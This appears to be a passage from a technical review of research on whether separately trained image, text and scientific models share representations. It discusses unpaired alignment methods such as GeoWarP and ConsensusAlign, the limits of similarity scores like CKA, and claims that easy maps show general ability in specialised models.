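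Schnaus and colleagues tested seven versions of image encoders, all trained without text, with three language models. They fitted the maps on images from one half of COCO's training set and captions from the other, about 41,000 items each, and tested them on 40,504 other captioned images. GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM (lower is better) over the 21 combinations was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec. vec2vec was generally close to chance. CLIP, which was trained on image-caption pairs, scored 0.0006.

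A score of 0.154 means that, on average, about 6,200 wrong captions were closer to a converted image than the right one was, compared with about 24 for CLIP. GeoWarP therefore usually finds the right region of the text space but seldom the right caption.

The results behind the average also vary widely between encoders. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) reran GeoWarP on the same 21 combinations in *From Pairwise to Collective*. The FOSCTTM ranged from 0.014 for the smaller DINOv2 with Qwen3-8B to 0.447 for the image encoder iBOT-B with the text encoder MPNet.

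The maps preserved some information about categories. To classify a picture, Schnaus and colleagues converted its embedding and chose the closest class description. Across the 21 combinations, this correctly classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10% by chance. On ImageNet-100, the right class was among the top five for 27% of pictures, compared with 5% by chance. With the models used in the 2025 study, GeoWarP classified 69% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 37% for the earlier method, even though only the earlier method had worked directly on CIFAR-10.

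COCO's images and captions come from the same collection, so both cover the same mix of subjects. In a harder test, the researchers kept the COCO images but took the text from a collection of paragraph-long descriptions. The average FOSCTTM rose to 0.236. Most combinations did about as well as before, and the decline came mainly from how the researchers used Qwen3-8B. They asked it to imagine each scene and averaged the hidden states of its reply, which helps with short captions but not with long ones. Yin and colleagues note that some of the described images are also in COCO, so the two collections are not fully separate.

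Schnaus and colleagues also tested whether an image generator could use the converted vectors. They trained the generator on DINOv2 embeddings of photographs, without any text, and then gave it converted caption embeddings. To score each generated picture, they had another model answer questions about it based on the caption. With a conversion learned from no pairs, 59% of the answers were right. The figure was 53% for an ordinary linear map fitted on 100 pairs, 24% for a random map, and 85% for a generator trained on tens of millions of pairs.

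MPNet, the text encoder in this test, was trained on text that included COCO captions. With Contriever, which was not trained on them, the result without pairs fell to 44%, below the 52% for a linear map with 100 pairs. Contriever differs from MPNet in other ways, so the captions may not explain the whole drop. Unpaired translation with Contriever still did much better than a random map.

### How many pairs the search replaces

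GeoWarP can also use known pairs. It keeps them fixed while matching the clusters and gives them as much total weight as the guessed pairs when fitting the map. For DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, Schnaus and colleagues compared GeoWarP with seven methods that rely on pairs. Six needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none, and the seventh fell short even with 1,000.

These encoders were unusually compatible, so the comparison favours GeoWarP. Yin and colleagues repeated it and added the much harder combination of iBOT-B and MPNet. The table gives the FOSCTTM for GeoWarP and for a plain rotation fitted only on the known pairs.

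| Known pairs | DINOv2 and Qwen3: rotation | DINOv2 and Qwen3: GeoWarP | iBOT-B and MPNet: rotation | iBOT-B and MPNet: GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.014 | – | 0.454 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.015 | 0.474 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.007 | 0.288 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.023 |

The unpaired search works better than using 100 pairs for the easy combination, but by itself it achieves almost nothing for the hard one, where a rotation fitted on ten pairs does better. The hard combination also has a good map, and fitting the rotation on 1,000 pairs recovers it.

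### Biology, chemistry, medicine and astronomy

Schnaus and colleagues applied GeoWarP with the same settings to data from several sciences:

| Field | What GeoWarP matched | FOSCTTM |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Two models of the forces between atoms | 0.001 |
| Neuroscience | Brain scans of different people looking at pictures | 0.033 |
| Biology | Gene activity and DNA accessibility in blood cells | 0.089 |
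| Biology | Gene activity and DNA accessibility in four cell lines | 0.209 |
| Biology | Gene activity and surface proteins of cells | 0.225 |
| Biology | Gene activity in human and mouse cells | 0.338 |
| Medicine | Microscope images of kidney tumours and gene activity | 0.369 |
| Chemistry | Mass spectra and molecular structures | 0.475 |
| Biology | Images of treated cells and their gene activity | 0.483 |
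| Medicine | Brain tumour tissue and MRI scans | 0.484 |
| Medicine | Tumour tissue and CT scans | 0.487 |
| Neuroscience | Magnetic brain recordings and text | 0.498 |
| Astronomy | Images of galaxies and their spectra | 0.574 |

The first three rows are clear successes, although two of them compare the same kind of data. The two materials models are also the small and medium versions of one model, MACE. For blood cells, GeoWarP did better than SCOT+, which was designed for such data and scored 0.121.

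The next four rows are partial successes. In a typical run, GeoWarP separated all four cell lines but matched two of them to each other. The surface-protein result also varied widely between random seeds.

The last six pairs are at or near chance. The CKA between the two sides was also low for these pairs, consistent with a general correlation between CKA and success. Some of the datasets were tiny, with 123 tissue samples for MRI, 149 words for the magnetic recordings and 168 patients for CT. Splitting so few items into 30 clusters leaves at most about six per cluster on average, so these failures are weak evidence about the models.

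The successes in biology also provide little evidence about specialised neural networks. All four comparisons of cell measurements that scored between 0.089 and 0.338 used raw measurements, or simple statistical summaries of them, as embeddings. The tests of tissue against CT, tissue against MRI and galaxy images against spectra used trained neural networks for both modalities, and all three scored near chance.

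### Brain scans and the choice between runs

An earlier study of the same brain scans, *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used mini-vec2vec and found a way to choose between runs without paired data. Eight people had each looked at up to 10,000 photographs, most of them different for each person. The researchers trained a separate encoder for each person, so that repeated viewings of the same photograph produced similar vectors. They then fitted ten candidate rotations from each person's embedding space to every other person's.

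They chose among these rotations using cycle consistency across three people. Converting from person A to B and then to C should give the same result as converting directly from A to C. The check needs only the rotations, not the pictures. With the chosen rotations, the right picture had an average rank of 2.7 among 515, compared with 1.7 for rotations fitted on pairs.

This rank corresponds to a FOSCTTM of about 0.003. Schnaus and colleagues tested the same method and got 0.035, averaged over all runs. The test images differed, but most of the gap probably comes from including bad runs that the consistency check had excluded. Choosing a good run without pairs is therefore sometimes possible, at least when there are three or more spaces to compare.

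### Pooling several encoders

ConsensusAlign, which Yin and colleagues published in November 2026, also uses additional encoders to guide the search. Many image encoders can process the same photographs, so the pairs between them are known. The same is true of text encoders. Only the pairs between images and texts are missing. The method has three steps:

1. Join the embeddings that all the image encoders give each photograph, and reduce the result to 768 numbers by keeping the directions of greatest variance. Do the same for the texts.
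2. Run GeoWarP's search once between the two pooled spaces, which gives a rotation C.
3. For each encoder, use the known pairs to fit an orthogonal map into its own pool. If Q is this map for an image encoder and R for a text encoder, the complete map between the two is QCRᵀ.

Yin and colleagues tested each of the same 21 combinations with five random seeds, for a total of 105 cases. They counted a case as a failure if its FOSCTTM was above 0.05. The table also gives zero-shot accuracy over ten image datasets and how often the caption nearest to a photograph was the correct one in Flickr30k, another captioned collection.

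| Method | FOSCTTM | Failures | Zero-shot accuracy | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP on each combination | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| ConsensusAlign | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% | 22.0% |
| Rotation fitted on 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% | 36.0% |

For iBOT-B and MPNet, the average FOSCTTM fell from 0.447 to 0.020. The other encoders help find the map, but using it requires only iBOT-B and MPNet. These two encoders must therefore have already shared the structure the map relies on, even though GeoWarP did not find it.

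The same approach worked between English and Chinese sentence encoders, none of them multilingual. Separate searches failed in 15 of 25 combinations. ConsensusAlign succeeded in all of them and found the right translation 89.5% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a rotation fitted on paired data.

How well pooling works depends on which encoders are included. In a larger collection, two versions of the MAE encoder did not match the others, and the search failed for four of five seeds. Giving such outliers less weight fixed this. With only two image encoders and two text encoders, the search succeeded in four of six runs.

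The images and texts must also cover similar subjects. When Yin and colleagues removed the captions of images that involved animals, about 22% of the text, the average FOSCTTM rose from 0.006–0.012 to 0.044–0.060. After they also removed vehicles and food, every combination failed. This is a serious limitation for specialised models, because a collection of protein structures and a general collection of text may have few subjects in common.

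### Why a failed search is weak evidence

A search can get stuck and miss a good map. GeoWarP's FOSCTTM was between 0.05 and 0.3 in 48 of the cases Yin and colleagues examined. In 44 of these, ConsensusAlign's map scored higher on GeoWarP's own objective than GeoWarP's map did. A better search could therefore have improved these results without changing the encoders or the objective.

In an even simpler example, Schnaus and colleagues used one speech encoder for recordings of two people reading the same sentences. After centring and scaling, the two sets of embeddings matched perfectly without any map. GeoWarP, which doesn't assume that the two sides use the same encoder, reached only 0.265.

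In other cases, a wrong map scores better on the objective than the correct one. Yin and colleagues tested five molecule encoders, none trained on text, with four text encoders. A rotation fitted on about 26,000 molecules and their descriptions had an average FOSCTTM of 0.056, so the spaces shared some structure. Without pairs, GeoWarP and ConsensusAlign performed at chance.

The researchers then gave GeoWarP's refinement step the good rotation as its starting point. After five rounds, the average cosine of the guessed pairs had risen from 0.27 to 0.47, but the FOSCTTM had worsened from 0.056 to 0.188. A more thorough search would not help here, because the method scores wrong pairings higher than the right ones. Radiology images and reports gave a similar result, with an FOSCTTM of 0.146 for a rotation fitted on pairs and about 0.5 without pairs.

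The six failures in the table of scientific data could have the same causes. The low CKA in these cases suggests that the spaces share little geometry, but CKA can be low even when a perfect linear map exists. Fitting a map on true pairs would be a much better test of whether the structure is missing.

### Checking a map without pairs

It is also hard to tell whether a search has succeeded. FOSCTTM and CKA both require pairs, and in the molecule experiment GeoWarP's objective was higher for a useless map than for a good one. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that they can't yet reliably tell from unpaired data whether two spaces are similar enough to align.

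Yin and colleagues tried checking a map by comparing the photograph-caption pairs it produced with those from reference maps between other encoders. A pair is more likely to be right if several independent searches find it. On COCO, this check scored a failed map lower than a successful one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for GeoWarP's objective. But the check's success rate fell to 80% when they excluded reference maps that used models from the same families as the map being tested.

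The score that separates good maps from bad ones also varies between datasets. The threshold chosen on COCO made no errors on the English and Chinese encoders, but on a smaller collection of images and captions it rejected 13 of 20 successful maps. For molecules, it rejected every rotation fitted on true pairs, including nine that met the 0.05 standard, because all the reference maps had failed. Cycle consistency has a related weakness, since maps that share the same error can agree with one another.

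A few known pairs would make the check much easier. A random map has an expected FOSCTTM of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.065 when averaged over 20 independent pairs. An average of 0.15 would be more than five standard errors better than chance, so 20 pairs held out from fitting can confirm even a coarse map.

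## What a map reveals that a similarity score does not

With paired data, a researcher can compute a similarity score or fit a map and test it. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions, as a two-dimensional example shows.

Let a, b and c be independent signals, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Consider two pairs of models:

- *Missing-signal pair:* X = (10a, b) and Y = (10a, c)
- *Rescaled pair:* X = (10a, b) and Y = (a, 10b), which is the stretched model from the first section

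With enough inputs, linear CKA depends only on covariances, which measure how strongly coordinates vary together:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X)‖ · ‖Cov(Y)‖)

Every model here has one coordinate with a variance of 100 and another with a variance of 1. Both ‖Cov(X)‖ and ‖Cov(Y)‖ are therefore √(100² + 1²), and the denominator is 10,001 for both pairs. Only the numerators differ:

| | Missing-signal pair | Rescaled pair |
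|---|---|---|
| Covariance of first coordinates | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Covariance of second coordinates | 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Numerator | 100² + 0² = 10,000 | 10² + 10² = 200 |
| CKA | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| Can a linear map turn X into Y? | No, c is missing from X | Yes, exactly |

The missing-signal pair has an almost perfect score, but no map of any kind can recover c from X. If a task depends on whether c is positive, a classifier that is always right with Y's own vectors will be right half the time with vectors converted from X.

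The scores are misleading because CKA gives so much weight to high-variance signals. Each shared signal adds the product of its variances in the two models to the numerator. In the missing-signal pair, a adds 100 × 100 = 10,000. If Y had contained b instead of c, b would have added 1 × 1 = 1 and raised CKA from 0.9999 to 1. But a low-variance signal can still be useful, since the receiver's next layer can multiply it by a large weight.

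Fitting a map doesn't automatically reveal the problem. In the missing-signal pair, the best linear map explains 99% of Y's variance, so the overall fit also looks excellent. The failure appears only when someone tests the converted vectors on a task that needs c.

The result also depends on the kind of map. In the rescaled pair, the best rotation leaves X unchanged, and the overall cosine between X and Y is only 0.2. A researcher who tried only rotations would conclude that the two models are very different, as they would from CKA.

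Some other scores would give the rescaled pair the maximum value. Klabunde and colleagues classify scores by the changes that don't affect them, and some scores are unaffected by any invertible linear change. Kornblith and colleagues object that such scores can't tell wide models apart on few inputs, but this objection doesn't apply to a linear map tested on held-out examples.

Real language models differ partly by rescaling, as the rescaled pair does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow converted word directions from one language model to another and measured their side effects on other words. With a rotation, these effects in late layers had a correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own directions. The correlation was 0.78 with an unconstrained linear map and 0.77 with a rotation combined with rescaling, so nearly all of the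 linear map's advantage over the rotation came from rescaling.

### When a high score guarantees a good stitch

Scores and maps do agree under some conditions. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* proves a bound on the error of a stitched network, assuming a linear stitching layer and a squared-error loss. It uses two quantities:

- r is the root-mean-square distance between the receiver's own vectors and the best linear prediction of them from the source's vectors.
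- κ limits how sensitive the receiver's remaining layers are. If their input moves by a distance d, their output moves by at most κd.

In terms of root-mean-square errors, the theorem is equivalent to

error of stitched network ≤ error of receiver + κ · r

The proof starts with direct matching, which produces converted vectors that are typically a distance r from the receiver's own. The outputs then differ by at most κr, so the stitched network's error is at most the receiver's error plus κr. A stitching layer fitted to the task does at least as well. For example, if the receiver's error is 0.3, κ is 2 and r is 0.1, the stitched network's error is at most 0.5.

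The paper presents this as a link between stitching and kernel alignment, but r measures something different from CKA. The value of r is 1 for the missing-signal pair and 0 for the rescaled pair, so the theorem guarantees a perfect stitch for the pair whose CKA is 0.02. The paper acknowledges that two representations can be similar for stitching but not in the kernel-alignment sense.

The guarantee in the other direction also has limits. In the missing-signal pair, r is small compared with Y's overall spread of about 10, but a receiver that relies on c must be sensitive to it, which makes κ large and the bound loose. Deep networks can also have very large κ, and most stitching experiments train classifiers with a different loss.

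The paper also shows that when the cut comes just before a final linear layer, the best stitched network does exactly as well as the best linear readout of the source. Such a stitch is equivalent to a linear probe, so its success provides no information about the receiver's representation. This is another reason to distrust good results at the last cut, such as those with random clouds of vectors.

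### CKA as a predictor of unpaired alignment

Schnaus and colleagues provide the best evidence that CKA has practical value. Across pairs of models from seven fields, including biology, chemistry and astronomy, CKA explained 69% of the variance in how well GeoWarP aligned them without paired data. The rank correlation between CKA and FOSCTTM was −0.82, so pairs with higher CKA usually had lower matching error.

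However, GeoWarP has much in common with CKA. It starts by matching clusters to maximise CKA, and its final map is a rotation, which leaves CKA unchanged. Two models like the rescaled pair would have a low CKA, and GeoWarP would also fail on them, even though a linear map can translate between them perfectly.

CKA is better at predicting whether an unpaired search will succeed than whether a good map exists. A good map can exist even when the search fails, as with the molecule encoders that Yin and colleagues tested. A rotation fitted on true pairs worked well for them, but every unpaired search did no better than chance.

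### Neighbour overlap in larger collections

Two critiques from 2026 cast doubt on how much agreement the similarity scores show. Koepke and colleagues base the first on a drop in image–text neighbour overlap from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grows from 1,024 pairs to 15 million.

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbours may be poor matches, and two models can agree on them just because nothing closer is available. With millions of items, each model finds much better neighbours, but by different criteria. Given a photograph of a car, the image model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions that mention the same make.

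Overlap between two models of the same kind, such as two language models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a bigger collection doesn't always destroy overlap. Image–text overlap also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size. Image and text models therefore place an item in the same broad region but seldom give it the same closest neighbours.

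An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times what chance would produce, which could support convergence. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. They also found that most of the remaining matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed. The result is good evidence against a single shared representation, but the models could still share a good deal of structure.

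They then examined what the models share, using ImageNet photographs with captions of up to 500 words. They used the agreement between different vision models as a ceiling. Image–text agreement reached 83% to 92% of this ceiling in CKA but only 51% to 58% in RSA (representational similarity analysis), which compares how two models rank the distances between all pairs of items.

Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA. When Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, RSA was 0.75; with the rest restored, it fell to 0.55. Image and text models thus resemble the missing-signal pair, sharing a few strong directions but differing in many weaker ones. The weaker directions aren't just noise, because different language models produced closely matching rankings of the similarities within a class.

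One of their results fits this account less well. If the disagreement were mainly about fine detail, we would expect image–text RSA to reach a smaller share of the vision ceiling within single ImageNet classes than across the whole collection. Instead, it reached a larger share, 77% to 85%.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

Gröger and colleagues address the inflated scores of wide and deep models. Their remedy compares each result with what the same models score after the pairing is destroyed:

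1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle at every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Convert the original score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

If the raw score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17.

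Across 204 combinations of vision and language models, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before calibration, which looked like strong evidence that better models converge. Calibration reduced that correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on distances or overall geometry. They call this the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and describe it as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Calibration removes most of the evidence for global convergence, but a correlation of 0.45 remains.

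Koepke and colleagues doubt that the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the collection, and image–text overlap survives at that level of detail in collections of any size. They think both studies measure the same coarse agreement.

### Replies in defence of convergence

One reply is that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are close, while CKA covers the whole collection and also depends on numerical similarities. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a new score that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. They connected all the items in each model's space with a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that joins them all, and counted the links the two trees shared.

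After calibration, this score generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. When You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths, both scores fell and the trends flattened. This supports the view that models are becoming more alike in which things they represent as related, though not in how far apart they place them. The new score still partly measures local structure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

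Koepke and colleagues found that newer language models no longer align better with vision models as their reasoning scores improve. In another reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst and colleagues (2026) attribute this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models with the image encoder DINOv3. The correlation between neighbour overlap and general knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, was 0.26 on a collection with short machine-written captions and 0.66 on one with detailed human descriptions. Calibration left the 0.66 unchanged, and shortening the descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59.

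The trend therefore seems to continue when captions describe the image well, although alignment did not correlate significantly with scores on school mathematics. But Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, so their results don't show agreement at the finer level where Koepke and colleagues found little. Overlap between image and text models was above 0.3 on the better-captioned collections, still well below the 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

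Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, also starts from the captions but treats them as a source of measurement error. Five people will describe the same photograph in five ways. A language model's vector for one caption therefore combines something common to all descriptions of the scene with something peculiar to that caption, and the peculiar part lowers CKA. Under certain assumptions about independence,

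observed CKA = corrected CKA × image reliability × text reliability

Each reliability lies between 0 and 1 and measures how consistently a model represents different observations of the same scene. Kutlu estimated these reliabilities from several captions per item. In a test on video clips, an estimate based on two captions predicted the CKA after averaging 6, 12 and 18 captions to within a mean of 0.004.

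The correction raised CKA between 11 language models and an image encoder on COCO photographs from 0.27–0.52 with single captions to 0.64–0.67. It can also change which model ranks higher. On the video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters scored 0.27 with single captions, compared with about 0.17 for Pythia-6.9B. After correction, the sentence encoder scored 0.52 and Pythia scored 0.55. The sentence encoder had ranked higher because it represents different captions of the same clip more consistently.

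On COCO, the main image encoder's highest corrected CKA with an image encoder from another family was only 0.06 above its average with three large language models. Kutlu had decided in advance to count a gap above 0.05 as genuine, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether this one was. The result is consistent with Koepke and colleagues, who also found that image–text CKA comes close to the vision ceiling. Their main evidence of disagreement came from scores that give more weight to fine detail, which Kutlu did not test.

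### Whether maps avoid the same problems

Testing on held-out data largely protects maps from the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found, because a map between unrelated models will perform at chance on new pairs. Choosing the best layer can still inflate the result unless the researcher chooses it on separate data.

Collection size is a problem for maps too. As candidates are added, the right match comes first for a smaller share of items, just as overlap falls when the number of neighbours is fixed. FOSCTTM, the fraction of candidates closer than the true match, stays roughly constant, but the number of closer candidates grows. For rotations fitted on true image–caption pairs, the average FOSCTTM of 0.004 meant that about 160 of 40,504 captions were closer than the true one. In a collection of 15 million, the same score would mean about 60,000 closer captions.

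Like similarity scores, maps show that detail is lost between image and text models. Linear maps between text encoders nearly always retrieve the exact text, but rotations between image and text embeddings usually miss the exact caption, even when fitted on true image–caption pairs. Maps therefore give little support to the claim that image and text models share fine structure.

Unlike a similarity score, maps can help explain a poor result. If a rotation fails and a more flexible map succeeds on held-out examples, the information was present in a different form, as in the rescaled pair. If the flexible map also fails despite plenty of training data, the information is probably missing or hard to extract. For example, Murphy and Brostow found that an unconstrained linear map between language models and image classifiers did only slightly better than a rotation, so the rotation's rigidity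 explains little of the shortfall.

Maps can also detect relations that a score misses. Murphy and Brostow compared the hidden states of language models with the image vectors inside the vision–language model Qwen3-VL. The correlation between the two sets of pairwise similarities was 0.07, below the 0.12 that shuffled data could produce by chance. Yet a map fitted on the same kind of vectors, from 512 captioned words, changed the object that Qwen3-VL named in 41% of tests. A score at chance level therefore doesn't rule out a usable map, though this result isn't evidence of convergence between separately trained models, because Qwen3-VL was trained on images with text.

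Neighbour overlap and matching accuracy measure different things. Overlap depends only on how images compare with other images and captions with other captions, so it does not measure whether a photograph lands near its own caption. Herbst and colleagues found more overlap between some separately trained image and text models than between the two halves of CLIP. But CLIP's FOSCTTM on COCO is 0.0006, better than the 0.004 for rotations fitted on true pairs between separately trained encoders, although the encoders in the two studies were partly different.

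A map can still mislead if its test examples are badly chosen. If c were positive whenever a was positive, a map from X to Y in the missing-signal pair would appear to recover the sign of c, although X contains only a. Similarly, a network that relied on colour could be stitched to one that relied on shape if colour and shape were correlated in the test examples. To find out whether a source contains c, a researcher needs test examples in which a and c vary independently.

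## Does an easy map show general ability in a specialised model?

A protein model learns only from proteins, but a simple map can connect it to a language model with information about almost every subject. It is tempting to infer that the protein model has some hidden breadth of its own. The argument goes like this:

1. A simple map can rotate, stretch or drop directions. It can't invent relations among new items that the source's vectors lack.
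2. If converted vectors work for items left out of the fitting, the source must already arrange those items in a way that the receiver can use.
3. The receiver learned its arrangement from text about the whole world, not from proteins alone.
4. The source therefore contains part of a general picture of the world, and that part could support tasks outside its own domain.

Some earlier results fit this argument. A map fitted on human genes worked to some degree for bacterial genes with no known human relative, and a map from text to images worked for classes it was not fitted on. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from similarity scores, which show a partly shared geometry between language models and models trained to turn verbal commands into actions. It suggests that training in one modality could help a model adapt quickly to another.

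The last step of the argument, from an easy map to general ability, is weak. A few landmarks are enough to line up a street map of Lyon with a world atlas, but the street map contains nothing about Tokyo. Similarly, researchers fit and test a map from a protein model to a language model on proteins, so its success shows only that the two models organise proteins in compatible ways. Different subjects may also share some structure, such as nested categories, but tests on proteins alone can't show whether the protein model could use that structure elsewhere.

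The answer also depends on what counts as outside the domain. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) distinguishes generalising, which means doing well on new examples from the same population, from transferring, which means staying useful when the task, instrument or population changes. A protein model that helps predict a property it never trained on has transferred to a new task, but its inputs are still proteins. We can call this *near transfer*. *Far transfer*, the stronger form of latent generality, would mean helping with a different kind of input.

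### Agreement among models of molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on specialised models. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials, proteins and text using similarity scores, without fitting maps between their embeddings.

Some of the models take a molecule as a SMILES string, a line of characters that encodes its structure (ethanol is CCO). Others take the 3D positions of its atoms, and most of these models are *interatomic potentials*, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Edamadaka and colleagues ran up to 50,000 structures from each of several datasets through the models and saved the activations of the last hidden layer.

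Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only close neighbours:

CKNNA(X, Y) = A(X, Y) / √(A(X, X) · A(Y, Y))

A(X, Y) is a sum over pairs of items in which the second is among the first's 25 nearest neighbours in both models. Each pair contributes the product of its centred dot products in the two models. Summing over all pairs instead would give CKA. Raising the number of neighbours to as many as 2,500 hardly changed which models scored higher.

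Models with the same kind of input agreed strongly. SMILES models and interatomic potentials agreed less. Their scores were still higher than the best reported between vision and language models, though the data and settings differed. Models of protein sequence and protein structure agreed almost twice as strongly as the best such pairs for small molecules.

The more accurate potentials also agreed more with the most accurate one, UMA Medium. The researchers measured accuracy by how well each potential predicted the energies of 1,000 materials, after subtracting the part that a linear formula could predict from the number of atoms of each element.

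When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the language models SMILES strings, the models' vectors agreed strongly with those of specialised SMILES models. They also agreed with the potentials' vectors about as well as the specialised SMILES models' vectors did. When the researchers gave the same language models atomic coordinates as text, the vectors were close to noise.

The agreement therefore depends on the input format as well as on the model. Part of it may come from the strings themselves, because similar molecules often have similar SMILES strings. The study included a random baseline but no hand-built one, such as counts of short character combinations. A hand-built baseline would show how much agreement the strings produce alone.

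### Alignment as a benchmark of generality

Edamadaka and colleagues propose this kind of agreement as a benchmark of "foundation-level generality". Good performance alone can't distinguish a general model from an overfitted one. They expect a general model's representations to agree with those of other good models, and an overfitted model's representations to be peculiar to it.

Their example is MACE-OFF, tested on small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset. It predicted the molecules' energies well but agreed only weakly with other good potentials. Orb-v3, which the better potentials tended to resemble, does much better than MACE-OFF on a more varied set of molecules. This fits the idea that MACE-OFF had learned something narrower.

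But MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while most of the other potentials were trained on crystals, and this alone may explain why it differs from them. The study's results make this plausible, because on familiar materials, potentials with different designs but the same training data agreed more than potentials with the same design but different data.

The training objective can have a similar effect. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small image networks on the same pictures, each with one of two objectives. The average neighbour overlap was 0.72 and 0.64 between networks that shared an objective, and 0.31 between networks that didn't. A low score may therefore only mean that a model's training was unusual.

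The benchmark also doesn't directly measure the general ability it is supposed to indicate. Agreement with UMA Medium rose with accuracy on familiar materials, at the task the potentials had trained on. QM9 is a better test of generality because its molecules were unfamiliar to most of the potentials, and agreement rose with accuracy there too. But the researchers measured agreement and accuracy on the same molecules, and chose the reference model for its accuracy on them. It would be more convincing if agreement on crystals predicted accuracy on molecules.

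*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) defines generality by expressivity, scalability, memorisation, multimodality and compositionality, but not by agreement with other models.

### Agreement on unfamiliar structures

The second main finding of Edamadaka and colleagues is a strong reason not to treat agreement as evidence of generality. They ran the models on OMol25, which includes biomolecules, electrolytes and metal compounds. UMA had trained on similar data, but most of the potentials had not.

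They compared models by *information imbalance*, which measures how well one model's nearest neighbours predict another's. For each item, find its nearest neighbour in model A, then find that neighbour's rank by distance in model B. With N items,

Δ(A → B) = (2 / N) · average rank in B

If A's nearest neighbours rank, on average, 50th of 1,000 items in B, Δ is 0.1. A value near 0 in both directions means the models contain much the same information, and a value near 1 means their neighbours are unrelated.

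On familiar materials, the weaker models' scores were often close to 1, so each model organised the structures in its own way. On OMol25, almost all pairs scored close to 0, although most of the models performed poorly. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models had collapsed onto similar representations that lacked important chemical information. The models also grouped by design rather than by training data, which suggests that their responses to these molecules depended more on network design than on what they had learned.

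Agreement between two models shows that they have the same information, but not that they have much of it. Suppose two models represent only the number of atoms in an unfamiliar molecule, one as n and the other as 2n. Their CKA is exactly 1, and doubling the first model's output gives the second's, even though neither model contains anything else about the molecule.

The evidence for a collapse is somewhat mixed. Describing the embeddings took about 10 dimensions for both OMol25 and one of the familiar materials datasets, so the vectors had not shrunk to a few directions. Alignment was higher on familiar structures when measured by CKNNA, but higher on unfamiliar ones when measured by distance correlation, which compares the distances between all pairs of items. A benchmark based on alignment could therefore rank the same models differently depending on the score.

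A map into a language model offers some protection against this mistake. If a vector contains only the number of atoms in a molecule, the language model will fail most questions about that molecule. Similarity scores, and maps between two models that lack the same information, can fail to reveal the problem.

### What the encoder, the map and the receiver contribute

Success with a language model is hard to interpret because it depends on the encoder, the map and the language model. The encoder must distinguish between items and group new ones usefully. The map must be flexible enough to convert the encoder's vectors. The language model must already contain the answers and be able to use the vectors it receives.

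An extreme example shows how little the encoder may need to supply. Replace a protein encoder with a table that assigns 1,000 random numbers to each of 1,000 proteins. Stack these vectors as the rows of X, and stack the language model's own hidden states for the proteins' names as the rows of Y. A random square matrix almost always has an inverse, so one can set

W = X⁻¹Y, which gives XW = Y

The map fits any set of targets exactly. The language model can now answer questions about all 1,000 proteins as well as if it had computed the same hidden states from their names, even though the table contains no information about the proteins beyond their identities.

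The map fails on new proteins because their random vectors have no relation to the right targets. The table below shows what happens as more proteins are used for fitting, assuming normally distributed random numbers and plain least squares.

| Proteins used for fitting | Variance explained on these | Squared error on new proteins (guessing the average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | Far above 1 |
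| 2,000 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 |

With d dimensions and n proteins, the middle column is d/n and the last is 1 + d/(n − d − 1). Even with 2,000 proteins, the map explains half the variance in the data it was fitted to and does worse than guessing on data it was not fitted to. An affine map also has an offset, which lets it fit one more protein exactly.

Tests on new items therefore rule out a random table. To pass them, an encoder has to place a new protein near known proteins with similar descriptions, but this may require only a good measure of similarity within the encoder's own domain. In the DNA study, copying the text representation of the most similar known gene gave most of the map's gain.

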